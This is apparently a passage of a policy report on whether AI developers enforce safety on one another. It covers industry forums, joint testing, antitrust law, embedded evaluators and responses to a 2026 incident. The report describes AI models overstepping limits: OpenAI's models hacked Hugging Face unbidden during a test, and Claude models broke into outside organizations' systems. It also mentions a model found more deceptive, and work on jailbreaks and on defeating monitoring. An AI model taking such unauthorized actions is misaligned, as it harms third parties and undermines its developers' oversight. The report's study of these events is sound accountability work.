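According to Amodei, this happens almost without fail, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. The leading company can do the most to raise its rivals' standards, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei admits Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

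The essay does not name a practice that spread this way. A company in the lead also has an interest in believing that its lead makes everyone safer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

Competition for recruits may have helped spread written safety policies among AI developers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, setting out which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government was asking developers for such policies at the same time, so recruitment cannot be the whole explanation. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but concedes that it has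 probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

### How to tell the two motives apart

Under shared fate, a developer wants every rival to adopt X, whoever gets the credit. Amodei came close to this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had happened to it. But Amodei's reason was that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That is a reason for a company to fear its own next accident more than the damage from OpenAI's.

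The two motives often lead to the same conduct. They should lead to different conduct in cases like these:

| Situation | Race to the top | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| A developer finds a weakness in a rival's model | It publicizes the weakness, so that customers and recruits notice the contrast | It tells the rival privately and helps repair it |
| It invents a better safeguard | It publishes the safeguard and takes the credit | It makes sure the weakest rivals get the safeguard, with or without credit |
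| A rival refuses to adopt a practice | It hires the rival's staff and wins its customers | It presses the rival, and punishes it if that fails |
| Outsiders cannot see who follows a practice | It gains little by adopting the practice | It still wants every developer to adopt the practice |

A single action rarely shows which motive a company is acting on. A company worried about shared blame may still take its complaint outside the industry when private pressure fails, as INPO did over the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

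The last row matters most for safety. Recruits can read a company's published policy, but they cannot easily see whether its staff ran the tests properly or secured a model it has not released. Competition for recruits therefore encourages visible practices most. The reward for a practice also shrinks as rivals adopt it, because a practice that every developer follows gives no one a reason to prefer one of them.

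### Anthropic's changed commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, used to commit the company to slowing down or stopping if it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment early in 2026. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas adds that OpenAI had responded to the same competitive pressure by spending less time testing models before release.

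This is good evidence that leading by example has limits. Anthropic evidently did not expect recruits and customers to reward this commitment enough to make up for falling behind. It may have been considering its influence over rivals as well as its profits, since Amodei believes a company can best promote a race to the top when it is ahead.

Anthropic went on making other sacrifices, so Thomas's argument that competition left it no choice is too strong. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints against Anthropic that included the dropped commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply, which defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological weapons. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei also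 said that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control.

But Anthropic could estimate what a delay would cost and end it when it chose. A promise to stop until the risks were under control committed it to a pause of unknown length and cost. Rivals also cannot rely on sacrifices that Anthropic makes case by case, so they have less reason to believe that they could safely slow down too.

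A developer's safety commitments can also depend on what its rivals do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes an Anthropic provision that lets the company weaken its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without them. The least careful developer can then lower the standard for others.

Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). This offer, combined with its refusal to stop alone, is what one would expect if stopping benefits the firms only when they stop together. The offer is weaker evidence than the retreat because it requires nothing of Anthropic until someone can verify that the others have stopped.

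### What developers can inspect and penalize

#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit founded in July 2023, is the closest thing AI developers have to a joint safety body. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, now part of SpaceX, stayed out, and no Chinese developer belongs.

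In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in their models, such as *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal a model or tamper with it
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or attack computer networks

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

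Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement does not give members a right to inspect each other. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, part of an online discussion about sharing safety research, notes that the agreement's full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. They also cannot tell which members share a lot and which only receive.

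A company gives up little when it shares a jailbreak with other developers, as when it adds a video to GIFCT's database. Reporting a dangerous capability is harder, because it may also reveal to rivals what a new model can do. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protections to encourage companies to share information.

Members have also used the Forum against outsiders. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that copied their models by training on the models' answers. Such cooperation protects the members' business without requiring any of them to be more careful.

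#### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped too readily with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, and that they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

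The companies published each other's faults, as we would expect in a race to the top. But Anthropic also reported that a competitor's models did as well as its own or better, which is unlikely to win it customers. Shared fate and ordinary scientific honesty both explain that better than a race to the top does.

The exercise covered only models already available to the public. Google, Meta and xAI took no part, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could penalize the other except by publishing what it found. Each also depended on the other for access to its models. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety tests.

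#### Criticizing xAI

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the report on safety tests that its main rivals usually published. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said his complaint was not about competition. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report "reckless".

Both researchers posted their criticism on social media and knew little about what xAI had done in private. One of xAI's advisers replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Anyone can make this kind of criticism, even of a company that belongs to no joint scheme, but it works only if the company cares what its critics think.

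xAI published a safety report on Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model. The criticism may have helped, but xAI had also just agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Either way, the researchers were asking for a document. Writing one costs far less than delaying a model, and a report shows readers only what the company chooses to include.

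#### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's alternative

Before Anthropic released Mythos, the model found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company set up Project Glasswing to give other organizations early access, so they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool. The participants included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, which builds a competing AI model.

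Accounts of the project differ on what the participants were checking. Free Systems describes over 50 organizations testing and vetting the model before its release. Singh, writing on antitrust for the University of Chicago's *ProMarket*, counts more than 40 companies and says they could use Mythos only to find and fix flaws in critical systems. By Singh's account, they were inspecting their own software more than Anthropic's conduct. Both agree that Anthropic chose to hold the model back, and the participants had no power to block its release.

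Through Glasswing, Anthropic helped Google repair flaws in browsers and operating systems, but neither company gained any say over how carefully the other built its AI models. The repairs resemble shared fate in one respect, since an attack using Mythos would have damaged Anthropic too.

OpenAI, xAI and Meta did not join Anthropic's initiative. OpenAI announced its own security initiative and promised to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access", which Free Systems interprets as a criticism of Anthropic's hand-picked list. Free Systems suggests that an independent board would make joining feel less like submitting to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran a scheme on their own terms, and neither had to satisfy the other.

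### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the *rule of reason*. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Lawyers call these agreements illegal *per se*.

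The law therefore treats a shared safety standard very differently from an agreed slowdown:

| What developers do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| One slows down by itself | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| They agree on common tests or safety standards | A court would probably weigh the benefits against the harms |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but still risky |
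| They agree to pause together | Possibly illegal per se |
| They jointly refuse to deal with a careless rival | Possibly illegal per se |

The third and fourth rows come from Felstead's analysis of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar models, and work resumes once the danger is under control. Felstead points out that features such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating would make the pause effective, but they also prove that an illegal agreement exists.

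Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk to people who never bought the product. But even if a company might eventually win, its lawyers have to consider years of litigation and the risk of triple damages.

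Penalties raise the same antitrust problem as pauses. Singh warns that Glasswing's participants could be accused of jointly refusing to deal with the companies they left out. Sharing information can also break the law, even without an agreement on prices. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint testing that would clearly do good.

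#### Do developers need an exemption?

In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain safety discussions between developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before starting work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman is right about anything a company can do alone, including letting in embedded evaluators, and probably about many shared tests. But companies that agree to limit output would still face legal risk.

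Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the renamed xAI. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs' evidence included the executives' public replies to Amodei and a July statement by AI company employees in favour of slowing automated AI development. The plaintiffs objected to an attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to each company slowing down on its own.

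The suit gives executives a reason to avoid discussing the subject with each other, even though a court may well find that publicly agreeing with an essay is not a contract or conspiracy.

Officials showed little interest in an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

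That suspicion has some basis. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one respondent noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Glasswing could restrict competition without anyone intending it, because Google could secure its browser early while smaller competitors had to wait.

Most of the experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the government would help. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. The department answers in a *business review letter*. During the Covid-19 pandemic it quickly issued such letters to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate. A favourable letter makes a later case much less likely but does not rule one out. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination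 Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Antitrust law therefore explains why developers have not agreed to pause, but it is a poor excuse for their weak inspections, because each developer could invite the same outside inspectors without agreeing with anyone to limit output.

### How the industry scores

Measured against the seven conditions for peer enforcement, AI developers look like this at the end of 2026:

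| Condition | Met? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The practice pays for firms jointly but not singly | Perhaps | Anthropic's retreat and its offer to pause fit, but nobody has measured the spillover |
| Rivals or trusted inspectors can see who complies | Partly | Outsiders can test released models, but few can see training or internal use |
| Penalties exceed the savings from skipping the practice | No | A company can ignore criticism or leave the Forum |
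| Someone has reason to pay for enforcement | Partly | The Forum's members are rich, but none has taken on the job |
| The most dangerous firms take part | Partly | SpaceXAI and Chinese developers are outside the Forum |
| Safer conduct costs less than advertising or lobbying | Unknown | Nobody has compared the costs |
| Firms agree on the danger or accept a joint decision | Partly | Several chief executives want to slow down, but they have no agreed limit |

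The main obstacle is finding a developer that will act against a competitor. A developer that did this would invite the same scrutiny of its own work, and the public might see its complaint as a sales tactic. Money is a smaller problem, since INPO's 2010 budget, split among the Forum's six members, would come to $16.5 million each.

Developers also agree less about the danger than their chief executives' statements suggest. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough between them to avert a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Developers are in a similar position, because they don't know which model will be the first to cause a catastrophe.

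A penalty strong enough to matter would probably have to come from companies that developers depend on. Free Systems suggests that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could refuse cloud computing to any developer that doesn't join an independent version of Glasswing. That would put strong pressure on developers to join, much as insurance keeps nuclear operators in INPO. But all three companies sell their own AI models, and if they agreed on the policy together, it might be an illegal boycott.

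Without new legislation, the FTC could penalize a company that publicly adopts a code and then breaks it, by treating the broken promise as a deceptive business practice. Free Systems reports that an advertising industry body working on this basis has issued more than 120 compliance actions. But an AI company can protect itself by promising less. When Anthropic removed its commitment to stop, it removed a promise the FTC might have enforced.

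## What other AI developers did after the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills, though nobody had told them to. They obtained some private data, but the damage was limited. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

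The incident is the closest thing yet to a test of whether a shared reputation makes AI developers safer. The responses of OpenAI's rivals are more informative than its own, because OpenAI had reason enough to act after its own accident. Anthropic gave up some time and money for safety, but its models had also broken into other organizations' systems, so it too had a separate reason to act. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have done little more than make statements, and no developer is known to have penalized another.

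### From July to December

- July 21: OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack, which Hugging Face had reported on July 16.
- July 28: More than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary.
- July 30: Anthropic disclosed three lesser incidents of its own.
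- August 26: OpenAI published a full report on the attack and the training it had paused.
- August 31: Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training too.
- September 12: Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, and promised to let in embedded evaluators. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon backed the call.
- September 28: News broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.
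- October 9: OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers.
- October 15: Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work as embedded evaluators.
- November 16: OpenAI announced a more limited pilot with four outside organizations.
- November 30: Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

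Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and had found all three incidents by the second day, the earliest dating from April. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

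One AI developer's disclosure led another to find its own problems within three days, and Anthropic encouraged the rest to run similar reviews. State laws did not require either company to disclose its problems, because they covered only incidents that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. US nuclear operators had shared far less with each other before Three Mile Island.

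### What the companies gave up

For two weeks, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research". The company also tightened its response to alarms. For the most severe ones, staff should now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

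Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and most of it had resumed by the end of August. The pause was a change of position for the company, which had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security and related work, but this was not a response to the attack on Hugging Face, though some press reports included it as one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates that effort to April, and most of the teams had met their targets by early summer.

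OpenAI gave up a planned product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Customers might have disliked such a model as much as regulators would, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

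Anthropic later put off *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, until January so that it could improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

These are the main costly steps, and how far outsiders can confirm them:

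| Company and step | Promised | Done by early December | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | Ongoing access like an employee's | Six METR staff in its offices | METR has published findings, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |
| Anthropic: next model | Delay of at least six weeks | Under way | Rests on Anthropic's word |
| Anthropic: internal use of new models | 14-day wait before capabilities research | Just announced | Too new to check |
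| OpenAI: training pause | Two weeks | Completed, with the largest run still on hold in late August | Rests on OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release in October | Shelved; successor released in November | Outsiders can see the missed release, but the tests were internal |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | Narrower access for four organizations | Evaluators have published their terms, but the work has only begun |
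| Google DeepMind and xAI: embedded evaluators | Hassabis and Musk backed the idea | No access known | Nothing to verify |
| Meta | No comparable promise known | No step known | Nothing to verify |

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate suggests that a delay can be expensive for a company and still barely slow the field. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its rivals don't have to wait. The delay could still make Anthropic's own next model safer if the company uses the time well.

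Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, not ad hoc decisions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator could verify that. Outside groups have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to know how a company monitors its models and how it responds when something looks wrong.

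Some of this access existed before July. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies had let METR study their most capable internal models and given it private information about how they used and monitored AI. In March, a METR employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The access promised in September was more permanent and included an office, an access badge and a company laptop.

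#### Anthropic and METR

The six METR employees at Anthropic have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face about adding it as an evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

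METR published two reports on Anthropic in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this finding even though it was awkward for the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that they cannot check the reasoning.

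#### OpenAI's pilot

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" in September and promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work but praises all four choices.

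Critics object to the limits on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

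OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo kept the right to explain publicly how any restriction affects its conclusions.

#### The dismissed researchers

Five weeks before it announced the pilot, OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but he said that talking to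 METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, and rules about sharing them matter more when evaluators work in the building. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the case could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. The three dismissed employees said in a letter that they feared communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, much as the NRC depended on contractors at Peach Bottom.

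#### Can evaluators be independent?

Karpf argues that evaluators without government backing will end up serving the companies they watch. Bank supervisors can work among a bank's employees because the law requires the bank to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. AI evaluators have no such protection. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so Karpf expects evaluators who earn much less to eventually apply there. If they are paid as much as Anthropic's staff, the money may come from people invested in the company. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

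Apollo's argument about timing is the best reply. If the danger arises during development, even a government regulator will need people inside the company who understand how it trains its models. Voluntary schemes can train those people and show what access they need before a law exists. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold also suggests that evaluators can keep some independence, at least in the first few weeks.

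This answers the claim that evaluators are useless, but not Karpf's point about enforcement. INPO's inspectors also understood what was wrong at Peach Bottom, but they could not close the plant. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the evaluations may not achieve much if companies give the findings little weight.

The worry about money applies more to some evaluators than others. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Anthropic's other partners include Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. An evaluator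 with that much money at stake in a partnership has a strong reason to keep its partner happy.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites posts by Hassabis, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as calls for embedded evaluators. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. There is little sign that these companies gave anything up. METR's *Updates*, a list of its published work, includes several reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI between July and early November, but none of Google, Meta or xAI. Those three companies may have given other evaluators access or kept the results of any reviews private.

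Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI appeared in public to act as if the incident had happened to it. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. That month Musk predicted that xAI's next major model would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK. Frequent releases do not prove that a company is careless, and Google may have slowed work that outsiders cannot see.

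### Why Anthropic acted

Anthropic's disclosure in July does not fit well with the idea that it was mainly protecting a shared reputation. News that a second developer's models had also attacked outsiders made it harder to blame OpenAI alone, and nuclear operators with the same worry had tried to keep damaging evidence out of the news. Anthropic was also not simply trying to look better than OpenAI, since two of the three organizations did not know that anything had happened. But once Anthropic had found the incidents, it had to warn the organizations, and any of them might have gone public.

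Anthropic protected its own reputation to some extent. It argued that its incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, and pointed out that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. A month later, it accepted that alignment was part of the problem. It also admitted in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

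Fear of the technology itself explains more. In the September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay describes AI's growing role in building its successors as a separate reason to slow down. These dangers would be reasons for caution even if the public could tell every AI company apart. The pauses fit this explanation too, because both companies focused them on the kind of training they thought had contributed to their own models' behaviour.

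Anthropic was interested in slowing down before the incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in early June that the company wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause. At the time, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Altman's support for Amodei's plan in September was therefore a bigger change from his company's earlier position than the plan was from Anthropic's.

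#### Staff, investors and customers

Employees pushed in the same direction through an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours of its publication, and some in the industry credited it with the training pauses. An Anthropic researcher also resigned with a public warning shortly before Amodei's September essay. In 2023, tens of thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no developer stopped, because none could be confident that its rivals would do the same, as an article in Lawfare explains. A company's own staff are harder to ignore because they can leave. But the 2026 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the letter was not only a protest by staff against management.

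Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a pause in June, days after it had reportedly filed for its offering. A company about to seek investors might want to look responsible, or to warn them that its technology is extraordinarily powerful. The timing suggests such a motive, but this explanation fits OpenAI less well, since OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. A planned offering can also strengthen shared fate, because an accident at a rival just before the sale could cost a company billions.

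Karpf thinks commercial advantage drives the whole plan, and that Anthropic's proposals all benefit the company and would change if they got in its way. A slowdown that bound every developer could help Anthropic stay ahead. But a delay that binds only Anthropic gives rivals a chance to catch up, so commercial advantage is a poor explanation for the six weeks unless the company expects the delay to win it customers or recruits. Nolan suggests that it might, describing OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. This race to the top doesn't require either company to care about the other's accidents.

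Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta signed the same letter, and their employers presumably had some shared reputation to lose. Yet the costly steps that outsiders can see came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had disclosed attacks by their own models. This suggests that developers respond more to their own accidents than to a rival's. The evidence is thin, because there are only five companies and these two differ from the others in more than their accidents. For example, they depend almost entirely on AI for their income, whereas Google and Meta have large advertising businesses.

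### Did anyone penalize OpenAI?

No developer is known to have cut off OpenAI, withheld information from it or made cooperation depend on its conduct. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report. Even Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

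OpenAI did face pressure to explain itself. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry wanted it to share what it had learned. OpenAI published a long account four weeks later, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published an independent investigation the same day. Anthropic then used the details to design simulations for testing its own models, and thanked OpenAI for sharing them. One reasonable argument for leniency is that punishing a company that discloses an accident might have discouraged other companies from disclosing theirs. That argument does not explain why OpenAI's rivals imposed no consequence when its evaluators received less access than Altman had promised.

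Anthropic was firmer with the organizations that test its unreleased models. It asked those working with reduced safeguards to commit to safety practices, and resumed outside cybersecurity tests only once these were in place. A developer can refuse to supply its models to a careless evaluator, and chemical manufacturers had used the same kind of leverage over their distributors. Anthropic has no such leverage over OpenAI, which does not need Anthropic's models to build its own.

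## How fear of regulation has shaped what AI developers do

A law prompted by one AI developer's accident can restrict every developer. Competitors therefore share an interest in avoiding such laws, even if customers can tell the companies apart. So far this has led AI developers to spend heavily on politics and to sign a voluntary accord at the White House, but not to police each other. The threat of new federal rules is too weak to make them police each other, and the local votes against data centers have little to do with how safely developers build their models.

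### Safety, lobbying or a law for everyone

For the five invented firms, the same fear can lead to very different behaviour, depending on how likely regulation is. Suppose an accident at one firm may lead to a law that costs each of the other four $8 billion. If the chance of such a law is 50 percent, the expected spillover is $4 billion for each of them, and adopting the safety practice together saves the firms more than it costs. If the chance is 10 percent, the spillover is only $0.8 billion. Each adoption then saves the industry about $0.4 billion a year, less than the $0.5 billion it costs. The practice breaks even at a chance of about 21 percent.

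The firms can also lobby. Without the practice, an accident happens about once every five years. Lobbying that cut the chance of an accident leading to a law from 50 to 10 percent would save the other four firms $12.8 billion per accident, or about $2.6 billion a year. If all five firms adopted the practice instead, the industry would be only $1.4 billion a year better off. Lobbying is the better investment unless it costs more than about $1.2 billion a year. After successful lobbying, the practice would cost the firms more than it saved them.

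A firm may also want a law that makes everyone adopt the practice. Each firm then gains the same $0.28 billion a year as it would from universal voluntary adoption, and nobody has to pay to punish a holdout. A firm that already follows the practice gains more, $0.48 billion, because it has nothing further to spend. But a firm may also support a useless rule if complying costs its rivals more. When a company asks for regulation, outsiders cannot easily tell which motive it has.

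### What developers have to report

California passed the first US law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. SB 53 was narrower, but it still lost some of its safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

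California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The requirement covers deaths and injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, but otherwise mostly concerns catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Not every change to the bill favoured the industry, since the threshold was 100 deaths in an early Assembly analysis and 50 in a later one.

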